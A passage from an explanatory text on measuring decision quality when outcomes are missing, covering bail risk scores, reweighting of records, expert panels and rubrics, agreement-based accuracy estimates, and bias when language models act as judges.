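The system is right about 8 + 54 = 62 of the released defendants, so its accuracy is between 62% and 92%. It is certainly more accurate than the judge, even though their ranges overlap heavily. When the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only the 14 disagreements affect the comparison. Among the 10 released defendants whom the system would have detained, it is right about 8 and the judge about 2, which puts the system ahead by 6 correct decisions. The judge may be right about anywhere from none to all of the 4 detained defendants whom the system would have released, so the system's lead is between 2 and 10.

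The low end of that lead comes from assuming that every unknown outcome would have proved the judge right. Liu and colleagues use the same idea to test whether an organisation could replace its current algorithm with a better one. They fill in each missing outcome with whatever would make the current algorithm right. If the new algorithm still makes fewer errors in both of two social groups, without a larger gap between the groups' rates of favourable decisions, then those results hold whatever the missing outcomes really are. Their proof applies to yes-or-no outcomes when every error counts equally.

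### Comparing judges who release at different rates

An evaluator can narrow the bounds by comparing decision-makers of different leniency. Suppose the court assigns cases at random, so a second, more lenient judge sees a similar mix of people. This judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 25 fail to return. If the judge had released all 100, between 25 and 35 would have failed to return, depending on how many of the 10 detained defendants would have done so.

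Apart from chance differences, the same range applies to the strict judge's 100 defendants. Since 14 of them failed after release, between 11 and 21 of the 30 detained would have failed if released. So the strict judge was right in 67% to 77% of cases, a range a third as wide as before.

The difference between the judges is exact. Let *F* be the number of defendants in 100 who would fail if released. The number of correct decisions is then:

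- Strict judge: 56 + (*F* − 14) = 42 + *F*
- Lenient judge: 65 + (*F* − 25) = 40 + *F*

The strict judge makes 11 fewer mistaken releases and 9 more needless detentions per 100 defendants, which is 2 fewer mistakes overall, whatever *F* is. But the two kinds of mistake may not be equally bad, and the lenient judge does better if a needless detention is more than 11/9, or about 1.22, times as bad as a mistaken release.

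The calculation assumes that cases are assigned to the judges at random, or nearly so, and that defendants would behave the same way whichever judge released them. If the lenient judge orders electronic monitoring and the strict one doesn't, the comparison partly measures the effect of monitoring.

### Randomising only the advice

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to decisions made with and without advice. The system generates a recommendation for every case, and chance determines whether the judge sees it. The judge makes every decision, so researchers can use this design even where software cannot legally decide.

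To compare the two halves, the evaluator gives 1 point to each released person who reoffends, subtracts a fixed amount for each released person who doesn't, and gives 0 to everyone who wasn't released. The fixed amount is the weight given to a needless restriction relative to a mistaken release. The difference between the two average scores equals the difference in expected loss. The evaluator doesn't need to know what the people who weren't released would have done, because randomisation makes the share of people who would reoffend if released the same in both halves.

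These estimates assume that the advice affects people only through the judge's decision. That would be false if, for example, a defendant heard in court that software had rated them dangerous and behaved differently because of it. The estimates also assume that seeing the advice in one case does not change how the judge decides the next. The researchers used only first arrests to make this more plausible.

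Judges make every decision in such a trial, but the evaluator can still put bounds on how well the system would do alone, as in the table of 100 defendants. The bounds are narrow when the judge rarely imposes a restriction that the system advises against.

Ben-Michael and colleagues ran such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge either released the arrested person on a signature, with no deposit, or set cash bail. The system was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to rate the risks that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation. The analysis covers 1,891 first-arrest cases, and the judge saw the recommendation in 948 of them.

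Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from 70% to 75.5% but did not clearly improve the decisions. The estimates below come from Shin's *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a guide to the data by one of the researchers. The outcome is new crimes, and the estimates are in percentage points of all cases, with positive numbers meaning more errors. Standard errors are in brackets, and ranges are bounds.

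| Comparison | Needless cash bail | Release followed by a new crime | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with advice, minus judge alone | +2.4 (2.2) | +1.8 (1.8) | +4.2 (3.6) |
| Score alone, minus judge alone | +6.7 to +12.7 | −4.0 to +2.0 | +2.7 to +14.7 |
| Score alone, minus judge with advice | +4.2 to +10.2 | −5.8 to +0.2 | −1.6 to +10.4 |

The first row is compatible with anything from about 3 points fewer errors to 11 points more. The trial therefore found no sign that the advice helped, but the advice could still have reduced or increased errors.

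The score alone would have made worse decisions than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed needless cash bail more often. It recommended cash bail for 36% of people, while the judge imposed it on about 25%. Without advice, the judge imposed cash bail against the score's recommendation in 9.4% of cases, and only the hidden outcomes of these cases affect the comparison. Combining both halves of the trial reduced the width of the bounds on each kind of error to 6 points.

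The bounds in the table don't include sampling error. Once Ben-Michael and colleagues allow for it, the judge alone is clearly better than the score alone only if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. An earlier version, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), gives thresholds of 1.63 for missing court and 0.35 for violent crime. The threshold for violent crime is probably so low because only 5% of people were arrested for a new violent offence, so by that measure most cash bail is needless. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100 for needless cash bail, and the score alone was not clearly better than the judge alone at any of them.

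They also gave the facts behind the score to Llama3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to decide as a Dane County judge would. It too would have imposed much more needless cash bail than the judge, with no clear difference in mistaken releases. The result is weak evidence about current models, and Llama3 had only the information on the form, whereas the judge held a hearing.

The researchers then looked for a rule for when the judge should see the score. The best rule they found would show it only for people with high ratings on all three risks, and would reduce the error rate by about 1 percentage point.

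These results are provisional. Shin warns that the data cover only half of the trial's observations and half of the follow-up period, and serve to illustrate the method. The analysis also defines a correct decision only by what a person would do if released on a signature. If they would commit a crime, setting bail counts as correct, even if they would pay it and commit the same crime. To account for this, the researchers would need to know what each person would do under both decisions, which requires stronger assumptions.

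### Reweighting other people's choices

Many organisations can't run a trial but have years of records. Weighted importance sampling uses these records to estimate how well a policy would have done if people had followed it. The method gives more weight to choices that the policy would make often but people made rarely.

Suppose a hospital has treated 100 healthy patients and 100 sick ones. Doctors gave treatment A to 80% of the healthy patients, and it worked for 90% of those. They gave it to 20% of the sick patients, and it worked for half of those. The evaluator wants to know how well A would work if everyone received it.

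| | Received A | Successes | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 80 | 72 | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 100 | 90 |
| Sick | 20 | 10 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 100 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 82 | | 200 | 140 |

The raw success rate under A is 82%, which is too high because most of the patients who received it were healthy. The weighted rate is 140 / 200 = 70%.

The general weight is the probability that the policy would make a choice, divided by the probability that the people on record made it. Suppose a system recommends treatment A for healthy patients and treatment B for sick ones. The evaluator would use only the healthy patients who received A and the sick ones who received B. If half of all patients are healthy, and A worked for 90% of the first group and B for 60% of the second, always following the system would succeed in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 75% of cases.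 The evaluator can compare this with the doctors' actual success rate.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, while ordinary importance sampling divides by the number of patients. Both are 200 in the example, but suppose that by chance 24 sick patients had received A, with 12 successes. The weighted successes would add up to 150 and the weights to 220. The ordinary estimate would then be 150 / 200 = 75%, and the weighted estimate 150 / 220 = 68%, which is closer to the true 70%. The weighted estimate also always stays within the range of the recorded results, whereas the ordinary one can exceed 100%.

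Large weights make the estimate less precise. The 100 patients who received A give only about as much precision as 64 equally weighted patients would, because the 20 who were sick carry so much of the total weight. If no sick patient had received A, the evaluator could not calculate the estimate. The problem grows when a policy covers a series of decisions, as in the sepsis study in the next section, because the weights from each decision are multiplied together. If doctors made the policy's choice half the time at each of ten steps, a patient whose treatment matched the policy throughout would have a weight of 1,024.

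### Reasons that nobody wrote down

Reweighting assumes that the record contains everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. Suppose half of the sick patients are frail, but the hospital doesn't record frailty. Doctors notice it and give A only to the sick patients who aren't frail. A works for 50% of those patients but would work for only 10% of the frail ones. If every patient received A, it would succeed for 30% of the sick patients and 60% of patients overall. The records are the same as before, so the reweighted estimate is still 70%. Adding more patients would narrow the confidence interval around that estimate without correcting the error.

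Without the assumption that the doctors had no unrecorded reasons for their choices, the evaluator can only calculate bounds on treatment A's success rate. Treatment A worked for 82 of the 200 patients, and nobody knows how it would have worked for the 100 who didn't receive it. If everyone had received it, it would have succeeded in between 41% and 91% of cases. Narrowing that range to a single figure of 70% depends entirely on the assumption.

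Other assumptions fall in between. For example, experienced doctors might accept that the record is complete for healthy patients but not for sick ones, and judge that A would work for 10% to 70% of the sick patients who didn't receive it. The overall success rate would then be between 54% and 78%. This range is much more useful than 41% to 91%, and readers who disagree with the doctors can see which number to change.

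Shen and colleagues, who studied the cardiac arrest patients described in the first section, doubt that weighting can recover those patients' missing outcomes. Doctors stop treatment because they expect a patient not to recover, and recovery is what the model is supposed to predict. Doctors may also act on things they notice at the bedside but never record.

A model trained as if every patient who died after treatment was withdrawn could not have recovered mostly learns to predict when doctors withdraw treatment. Shen and colleagues instead used experts' estimates of each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. They did not treat these estimates as ground truth, and they scored each model separately on the 1,068 patients with known outcomes and on the rest.

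| | Trained on known outcomes only | Also trained to match the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes: how often it ranks a patient who recovered above one who didn't | 88.2% | 88.4% |
| Known outcomes: average squared error | 0.116 | 0.407 |
| Unknown outcomes: average distance from the experts' estimate | 41 points | 5 points |

The two models rank the known cases equally well, but ranking does not show how their probability estimates differ. The first model gives the other patients far higher chances of recovery than the experts do. It was trained on a group in which 68% recovered, and doctors tend to stop treating patients whose chances look much worse than that. The second model matches the experts but does worse on the known cases than someone who answered 50% for every patient.

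The experts' estimates can't show which model is better for the patients whose outcomes are unknown. If the experts are as pessimistic as the doctors who stopped treatment, a model that matches their estimates only reproduces that pessimism.

### Which missing outcomes to pay for

An organisation can sometimes pay to find out a missing outcome, for instance by opening a container it would have let through. Some outcomes are more informative than others. In the example of the judge and the system, the outcomes of 4 detained defendants would show exactly how far the system is ahead of the judge, and the other 26 would add nothing. *Hidden Tails* (2026) does something similar for tail risk, the average loss in the worst cases. Selective records leave a range of possible values for tail risk, and the paper ranks missing outcomes by how much each would narrow that range per unit of cost.

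Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, ask the same question about whole ways of working. An organisation whose staff work with a system sees only the results of the two together. To find out whether the two do better together than either would alone, it has to replay some cases without the advice and some without the person. Replays cost money, so it needs to choose which cases to replay.

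The method gives each case one probability of being replayed without the advice and another of being replayed without the person. To set these probabilities, the organisation runs a small pilot in which it handles every case with the person and the advice together, with the person alone, and with the advice alone. A replay is more likely if its result is hard to predict and less likely if it is expensive. Its probability is inversely proportional to the square root of its cost, so a replay that costs four times as much is half as likely. The method also spends more on whichever comparison is harder to settle, because the joint approach has to do better than both the person alone and the advice alone.

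The estimate combines predictions with weighted corrections. Suppose a model predicts that a person working alone would score 0.6 on each of five similar cases. The organisation replays each case without the advice with probability 0.2. It ends up replaying one, and the person scores 0.8, so the prediction was 0.2 too low. This error is weighted by one over the replay probability, 1 / 0.2 = 5, and the case counts as 0.6 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.6. The other four stay at 0.6, and the average is 0.8. Unrecorded reasons for selecting a case can't distort the weights, because the organisation set the probabilities itself and drew the cases at random. Poor predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

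Khosravi and Huo tested the method in simulations where the joint approach was truly better than both alternatives. They mainly compared the method with Neyman allocation, a standard method that accounts for uncertainty and cost but not for which comparison is harder to settle.

| Situation | Their method finds that the joint approach wins | Neyman allocation does |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison is much harder | 77.1% of runs | 65.1% |
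| One kind of replay costs five times as much | 57.9% | 54.1% |
| Both comparisons are about equally hard | 39.1% | 44.4% |

The new method is worth using when an organisation already suspects which alternative will be hard to outperform. When one comparison was set exactly at the break-even point, the method wrongly identified the joint approach as the best in fewer than 4% of runs.

Both comparisons, with people alone and with the system alone, matter in practice. Khosravi and Huo reanalysed 8,723 readings of chest X-rays and possible melanomas in six settings. In all six, clinicians with the system's help scored higher than clinicians alone but lower than the system alone. A hospital that tested only whether the system helped its doctors would have missed that the system scored higher without them. On a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, by contrast, people and agents together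 solved 31% of tasks, compared with 19% for people alone and under 1% for agents alone.

A clinician who replays a case without the automated advice may remember it, so the second reading doesn't reliably show what they would have done alone. Someone also has to be able to score the replayed work, for example by running a program's tests. Replaying a bail hearing without the risk score would show what the judge decides unaided. But if the judge now released someone who was jailed after the original hearing, the replay would not show whether that person would have come back to court.

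## Expert panels and stronger programs as judges

If nobody can recover a missing outcome, an evaluator can use a panel of experienced colleagues, or a program that outperforms people at the task, as a judge of the decision. Because the score then compares one judgment with another, the evaluator needs some reason to believe that the judge is right more often than the person who made the decision, and that the judge's mistakes differ from those of the system that gave the advice.

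### Five experts on sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that often lowers blood pressure. Doctors respond with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but the right balance depends on the patient. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested a system that advises on this balance. It finds the 100 most similar patients on record, calculates their death rate under each of 12 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, and recommends the combination with the lowest rate.

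The researchers first used weighted importance sampling, the reweighting method from the previous section, to compare the system's choices with doctors' choices for 6,928 patients. The score depended mainly on survival, with 15 points for leaving hospital alive, −15 for dying, and small adjustments as a patient's condition changed. They then repeated the comparison for four overlapping groups of complex cases.

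| Patients | System's score minus doctors' score (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| All 6,928 | +2.97 (1.22 to 4.61) |
| Plausible treatments differ widely | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) |
| Abnormal readings in many organ systems | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) |
| Many plausible treatments | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) |
| Very severe illness | +2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) |

Following the system looked better overall, but not clearly better or worse in any of the complex groups. In the first two of those groups, the system did significantly worse relative to the doctors than it did among the remaining patients. Severe illness alone made no such difference, so the system's weaker results seem to come from ambiguous cases rather than very sick patients.

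To find out what physicians would do with such advice, the researchers used a panel to score individual decisions. They wrote up six complex cases from real records and listed 14 to 16 possible treatments for each, 88 in all. Five physicians, each with 15 to 22 years of experience in intensive care, rated every treatment from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). The physicians did this before the experiment began and without seeing the system's output. If their ratings of a treatment were within three points of each other, it received the median rating. Otherwise the panel discussed it and agreed on a score.

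The panel had to discuss 28 of the 88 treatments. The three-point limit also allows a lot of disagreement on a seven-point scale. A treatment rated 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5 would get a 4 without discussion, even though two experts thought it more likely to harm and two thought it more likely to help.

The researchers counted a decision as optimal if the physician chose a treatment with the highest score for that case. Each case had one to four such treatments. In the experiment, 228 physicians each decided four to six of the cases and received advice on all but one. The advice took one of three forms, chosen at random.

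| What the physicians saw | Optimal decisions | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The gain from a single recommendation, compared with no advice, was not statistically significant (p = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons). The recommendation led to significantly better decisions than the list of options to avoid, but that doesn't show that either was better than no advice.

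Physicians who saw a recommendation did much better than they would have by copying it, but this alone isn't impressive, because physicians who ignored the advice completely would also have done better. With advice, they chose the exact treatment recommended in 26.8% of decisions, up from 8.0% without it, and the increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones. But when the recommendation was poor, they also seemed to move towards neighbouring treatments, for example by accepting the advice on fluids and changing the vasopressor. In those cases, neighbouring treatments were optimal far more often than more distant ones. Scoring by agreement rate would count every such adjustment as a rejection of the advice.

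The panel's list of treatments put the system at a disadvantage. The list included two to four conditional plans per case, such as giving some fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the patient doesn't respond, but the system could recommend only its 12 fixed combinations. When the experts preferred a conditional plan, following the system could not produce an optimal decision, however well it predicted deaths.

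A deeper problem is that the experts and the participants had similar training. If standard practice is wrong about some kind of patient, both groups will tend to make the same mistake, and a system that learned a better approach from death rates would score low. Sivaraman and colleagues call both the panel's ratings and the estimates from records imperfect proxies for survival. Still, both gave reason to doubt the system in complex cases, and they are open to different errors. If doctors had unrecorded reasons for their choices, the estimates from records could be wrong, but the panel's ratings wouldn't be affected in the same way.

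### Scoring guides for open-ended answers

A panel can rate every option in advance only if the list of options is short. For written answers, experts can instead agree on a rubric, a scoring guide that lists the points a good answer might contain and how much each is worth.

*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) used such guides in a randomised trial with 92 physicians. The physicians answered questions about what to do for a patient, which often have no single right answer. For example, if a scan happens to show a two-centimetre lump in the lung, the best plan may be an immediate biopsy for a patient who is unlikely to return for follow-up, but occasional scans for one who has little time to live.

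A member of the research team, two generalists and two specialists in the relevant field wrote the grading guide for each of five cases. They used a modified Delphi process, in which experts give their opinions over several rounds and revise them in light of what the others think. The researchers tested the guides on two pilot groups and revised them again. Three graders practised on answers from ten people and settled their differences. In the trial, two of the three graded each answer without knowing whether the physician had used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI.

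The graders scored 328 of the 400 answers (82%) within 10% of each other and discussed the rest. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It ranged from 0.58 for one case to 0.90 for another. This shows that different people can apply the guide in much the same way, but they could also apply a bad guide consistently.

Physicians who could use GPT-4 as well as their usual sources scored 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those who had only the usual sources. The adjusted difference was 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 2.7 to 10.2). Physicians with GPT-4 also took about 119 seconds longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who had access to it.

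The guides gave credit for every answer the experts considered reasonable, and nobody would be expected to list them all, so a score of 43% isn't a failing grade. But this method can give a worse answer a higher score. Suppose a guide lists eight reasonable steps, worth one point each. A physician who names the four that suit the patient scores 50%, while one who names six of the eight, plus two that would harm the patient, scores 75%.

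Goh and colleagues acknowledge that their guides did not penalise wrong answers, and that physicians with GPT-4 may have scored higher just because they wrote more. Language models tend to produce long answers, and extra suggestions could earn points but not lose them. If the guide in the example took off two points for each harmful step, the second physician's score would fall to 25%. An evaluator could also limit the length of answers, or ask each physician to commit to one plan and score only that.

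Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, compare this trial with one on diagnosis. In the diagnosis trial, 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference was 2 points (interval −4 to 8). They list scoring as one possible reason for the different results, along with the type of task, the information available and how the physicians used the model. It would be premature to conclude that language models help more with treatment than with diagnosis.

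### Working out accuracy from agreement

The methods so far require the evaluator to trust the experts. But the evaluator can estimate how accurate the experts are from how much they agree with each other, even if nobody knows any of the correct answers.

Suppose two inspectors separately look at the same X-ray images and say whether each bag contains a weapon. Each is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

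*A* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

If each is right 80% of the time, they agree on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of bags. The evaluator can also run the calculation backwards:

*p* = ½ + ½√(2*A* − 1).

Agreement on 68% of bags implies that the inspectors are right ½ + ½ × 0.6 = 80% of the time. Inspectors who are right only 20% of the time would also agree on 68% of bags, so the evaluator must assume they do better than chance.

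The calculation also assumes that the two inspectors are equally accurate. An inspector who is right 90% of the time and one who is right 72.5% of the time would agree on 68% of bags too. With a third inspector, the evaluator can drop this assumption. An inspector's edge over guessing is 2*p* − 1, and for any two inspectors, 2*A* − 1 equals the product of their edges. If Ana and Ben agree on 74% of bags, Ana and Carl on 66%, and Ben and Carl on 62%, the products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Ana's edge is √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so she is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for Ben and 70% for Carl.

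Lehner (2014), in *Testing the accuracy of automated classification systems using only expert ratings*, uses this idea to score a system that may be more accurate than the experts. With *N* possible answers, and all wrong answers equally likely, the formula becomes

*A* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)² / (*N* − 1).

In Lehner's example, four raters sort ten cases into four categories, and only a third of the pairs of ratings agree. This level of agreement implies that each rater is right 50% of the time, twice as often as someone guessing, so the ratings contain information even though the usual standards would reject them as ground truth. If three raters choose category C and one chooses D, the probability that C is correct is 86%. Lehner then compares the system's answers with the most probable ones, allowing for the chance that the most probable answer is wrong.

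To see why that allowance matters, suppose three independent inspectors are each right 80% of the time. Their majority verdict is then right for about 90% of bags. If a system agrees with the majority on 82% of bags, an evaluator who treated the majority as ground truth would report an accuracy of 82%. But if *s* is the system's true accuracy and its mistakes are independent of the inspectors', then 0.82 = 0.9*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*), which gives *s* = 90%. The inspectors' answers are therefore enough to show that the system is more accurate than any single inspector.

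Lehner tested the method in simulations with five categories and three raters who were each right 60% of the time. With 200 cases, the estimates were consistently within 10 percentage points of the system's true accuracy, even for systems much better than the raters. With only 50 cases and raters who were right 40% of the time, the estimates had almost no relation to the true accuracy. When some cases were harder than others and some mistakes more likely than others, raters agreed more than the formula predicts. The method then overestimated the accuracy of the raters and of bad systems, and underestimated that of good systems.

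Lehner warns against using the method on forecasts. When doctors examine a patient separately, each takes something like a measurement of a disease that is already there. They can't measure an outcome that hasn't happened yet, so if they predict whether the patient will recover, they may agree only because they all learned the same rule of thumb. The sepsis panel's ratings were partly forecasts of this kind, so this method could not have shown that the five experts were right, even if they had all agreed about every treatment.

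### How shared advice inflates agreement

The calculation fails if the raters have seen the same advice. Suppose the two inspectors, who are right 80% of the time on their own, receive suggestions from a system that is right only 60% of the time. Each follows the system on half of the bags, chosen at random, and otherwise relies on their own judgment. Each is now right for 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of bags. Their agreement is:

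| | Share of bags | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow the system | 25% | 100% |
| One follows it | 50% | 56% |
| Neither follows it | 25% | 68% |
| All bags | 100% | 70% |

Agreement has risen from 68% to 70%, so the formula gives an accuracy of 82%. This estimate is 2 points higher than before, even though the advice has lowered their true accuracy by 10 points. If both always followed the system, they would agree on every bag and the formula would give an accuracy of 100%.

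An evaluator who wants to use agreement should therefore collect raters' answers before they see any advice, or use raters who never see it. This also applies to panels that write scoring guides or set reference answers. The sepsis experts did not see the system's output, but experts whose opinions the system had not influenced might be hard to find in a hospital that had used it for years.

### A few known answers

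Two people rarely decide the same case at work. Each patient has one doctor and each tax return one auditor, so there is no agreement to measure. Dong, Saar-Tsechansky and Geva (2025), in *A Machine Learning Framework for Assessing Experts’ Decision Quality*, developed a method for this situation that needs correct answers for only a few of each person's decisions. An earlier version, *A Machine Learning Framework Towards Transparency in Experts’ Decision Quality* (Dong, Saar-Tsechansky and Geva, 2021), sets out the steps:

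1. Train a separate model on each person's past decisions, so that it predicts what that person would decide in a new case.
2. For each of Ana's cases, combine the predictions of her colleagues' models, and measure how often she agrees with the result. Cases in which the models are more confident count for more.
3. Pool the few cases with known answers. Create artificial workers by reversing a chosen share of those answers. For example, reversing 20% gives a worker who is right exactly 80% of the time.
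4. Calculate the agreement score from step 2 for the artificial workers. Because their accuracy is known, this shows which accuracy goes with which score.
5. Use that relationship to convert Ana's score into an estimate of her accuracy.

The method also counts how many of Ana's checked decisions were right. It uses whichever of the two estimates appears more reliable, or a weighted average if neither is clearly better.

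The researchers tested this on tax audit records with 20 simulated auditors, who were right between 61% and 80% of the time. With five known answers per auditor, the estimates were off by 4.1 percentage points on average. Counting correct answers among the five, which can only give 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, was off by 14.2 points. With 100 known answers per auditor, both methods were off by 3.4 points.

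The advantage was smaller with real people. Forty online workers each judged whether 200 product reviews were positive or negative. With five known answers per worker, the average error was 6.0 points, compared with 9.6 for simple counting. A model trained only on the pooled correct answers did almost as well, at 6.2 points. Dong and colleagues point out that 200 decisions per person is little data, and that many organisations have far more.

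The method assumes that most people do better than chance, but it tolerates some shared mistakes. In one test, all the simulated workers were 20 percentage points more likely to err on a particular set of cases, and the method still matched or outperformed the alternatives.

Shared advice could be harder to handle. Suppose most auditors copy a system that is right 80% of the time, so the combined models learn to reproduce its answers, including its mistakes. A perfect artificial auditor would then agree with the models on only about 80% of cases, while an auditor who copied the system would agree on nearly all of them. The method would rate the copier at least as highly as the perfect auditor. Including the checked decisions would help correct this, but only if there were enough of them to affect the result.

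### Judging people with a stronger program

In some tasks, a program is so much better than people that it can replace the panel. Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory, has been one of these since 2016. Like chess, it has too many possible continuations for anyone to compute the perfect move. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, measure a player's decisions by what they call the Human-AI Gap:

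gap = value of the position after the program's move − value of the position after the player's move.

The program supplies both values, each roughly the player's chance of winning. If it estimates that chance at 61% after its own move and 57% after the player's, the gap is 4 percentage points. This gap is a form of regret that uses the program's move in place of the unknown best move.

Like expected loss, the gap reflects the size of a mistake, while the share of moves that match the program's counts every mismatch equally. An evaluator can also use the gap to compare decisions made in different positions, although a blunder matters little in a game that is already lost.

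Shin and colleagues used the open-source program Leela Zero to calculate the gap for 1.3 million moves by Korean professional Go players between 2014 and 2020. The average gap was about 3.5 points and the median 1.7, so a minority of bad moves accounted for much of the loss. The gap barely changed after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, although players could study AlphaGo's moves. It fell clearly in the first 50 moves of a game after October 2017, when Leela Zero and similar programs became available. These programs display a rating for each possible move and a predicted continuation of the game.

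The program has to be stronger than the people it judges. If it is only about as good as they are, a move it rates as a mistake may be an improvement that it failed to find. In Go, programs beat the best players under rules that everyone accepts, which is independent evidence that the programs are stronger.

The measure also needs a check that is independent of the program's evaluations. Shin and colleagues found that winners had smaller gaps than losers. They also studied a 13-year-old professional who confessed to using a program during an online match in 2020. Her average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.02 points in that match and 2.35 in her 51 others. This case shows that the measure can detect help from a program. But the difference between winners and losers is better evidence that a small gap means good play, because a player could also get a small gap by copying the scoring program's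 mistakes.

This matters for the main finding because some of the professionals probably studied with Leela Zero, which then judged their moves. Part of their improvement could be that they came to prefer the moves Leela Zero rates highly. In Go, the effect is probably small, because those moves also win games. For a treatment plan or a legal argument, there may be no equivalent of winning, in which case an evaluator could not tell whether people had become better or just more like the program.

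### When the adviser is also the judge

If the same program gives the advice and judges the decisions, anyone who copies the advice gets a perfect score. Suppose a program answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Ana copies every answer, so she also gets 80 right. Ben corrects 10 of the program's 20 mistakes and copies its other answers, so he gets 90 right. The table shows the scores Ana and Ben would get from three judges, each of which answers 80 of the 100 questions correctly.

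| Judge | Right about the adviser's 20 mistakes | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same program | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| A related program | 5 | 90 | 85 |
| An independent program | 16 | 68 | 74 |

(This assumes that the judge does as well on the 10 mistakes Ben corrected as on the other 10.)

Only the independent program ranks Ben above Ana, although all three judges are equally accurate. Ana and Ben give different answers to 10 questions, all of which the adviser got wrong. So for yes-or-no questions, a judge ranks them correctly only if it is right about more than half of those 10. A judge's overall accuracy is weak evidence that it will do so. A judge that is right about 94 of the 100 questions would still rank Ana first if its six mistakes were all among Ben's 10 corrections.

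Models can be related even when they are not the same program. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained small language models on answers written by one of three large ones, then used the large models to judge the small ones against each other. In a comparison between GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5, each judge gave the model trained on its own answers a win rate 23.6% higher, on average, than the mean of the two judges' win rates. For example, a judge might give that model 62% of the wins when the other judge gave it 38%. The bias was 19.3% when one of the large models had been developed from the other, 8.9% when they came from the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series. But between GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3, it was close to zero.

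The experiment involved only models, but someone who has worked with a language model for years may have picked up its style and habits. A judge from the same model family could then overrate that person's work, even if they wrote it alone.

Choosing a judge from another company removes only some of the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, particularly when they share a developer or underlying design, but also when they are individually accurate. Better models may therefore be better judges overall even as their errors become more alike.

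Automated judges can share errors even when they follow a scoring guide. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two kinds of automated judge applied scoring guides and agreed with each other more than with human graders. This held across vendors and for more expensive models. The shared errors might come from similar training, from applying the guides too literally, or from a tendency to avoid top marks. Some apparent errors might instead be the human graders' mistakes, since the graders also disagreed among themselves. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

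A panel of programs contains fewer independent opinions than it has members. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 scientific papers. The AI reviewers were models from three companies. On average, 21% of one AI reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's review, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less that is new than a second person would. Poor quality doesn't explain the overlap, since the best model's criticisms met all the quality standards 60% of the time, compared with 48% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper.

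Correlated errors can greatly reduce the precision gained by averaging a panel's scores. If the errors of five judges have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is only as precise as that of 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7 independent judges. Agreement among them is also weak evidence that they are right, because they may share the same error, as the inspectors could once both had seen the same advice.

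An evaluator can reduce the circularity by having the judge rate all the options before anyone decides, as the sepsis panel did, without being told which option the system suggests or the person chooses. This prevents deliberate favouritism but not shared mistakes. The evaluator can also have people who work without the system score a random sample of cases, and compare their scores with the program's.

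The most direct check is to test the judge on cases where the adviser is known to have been wrong. Suppose the judge gets 28 of 40 such cases right. That is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 82%, so the judge will probably give people credit for correcting the adviser. If it got only 10 right, it would tend to mark those corrections as errors, and the evaluator would need a different judge, even if this one was right about nearly everything else.

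## Testing consistency and fit with the person's own aims

A panel of financial advisers can't say which pension fund is right for a saver without knowing how much risk the saver wants to take. If the panel applies its own view of risk, it scores the saver against the panel's aims. An evaluator can instead check whether a person's choices are consistent with each other or with the person's stated aims.

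### Choices that conflict

Revealed preference is an economic theory that infers what people want from what they buy. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another was cheaper, the theory concludes that the shopper likes the first basket better. Take someone who spends 10 euros on apples and pears in each of two weeks:

| | Price per kilo (apples, pears) | Basket (apples, pears) | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
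|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1, 2 | 2 kg, 4 kg | 2 + 8 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
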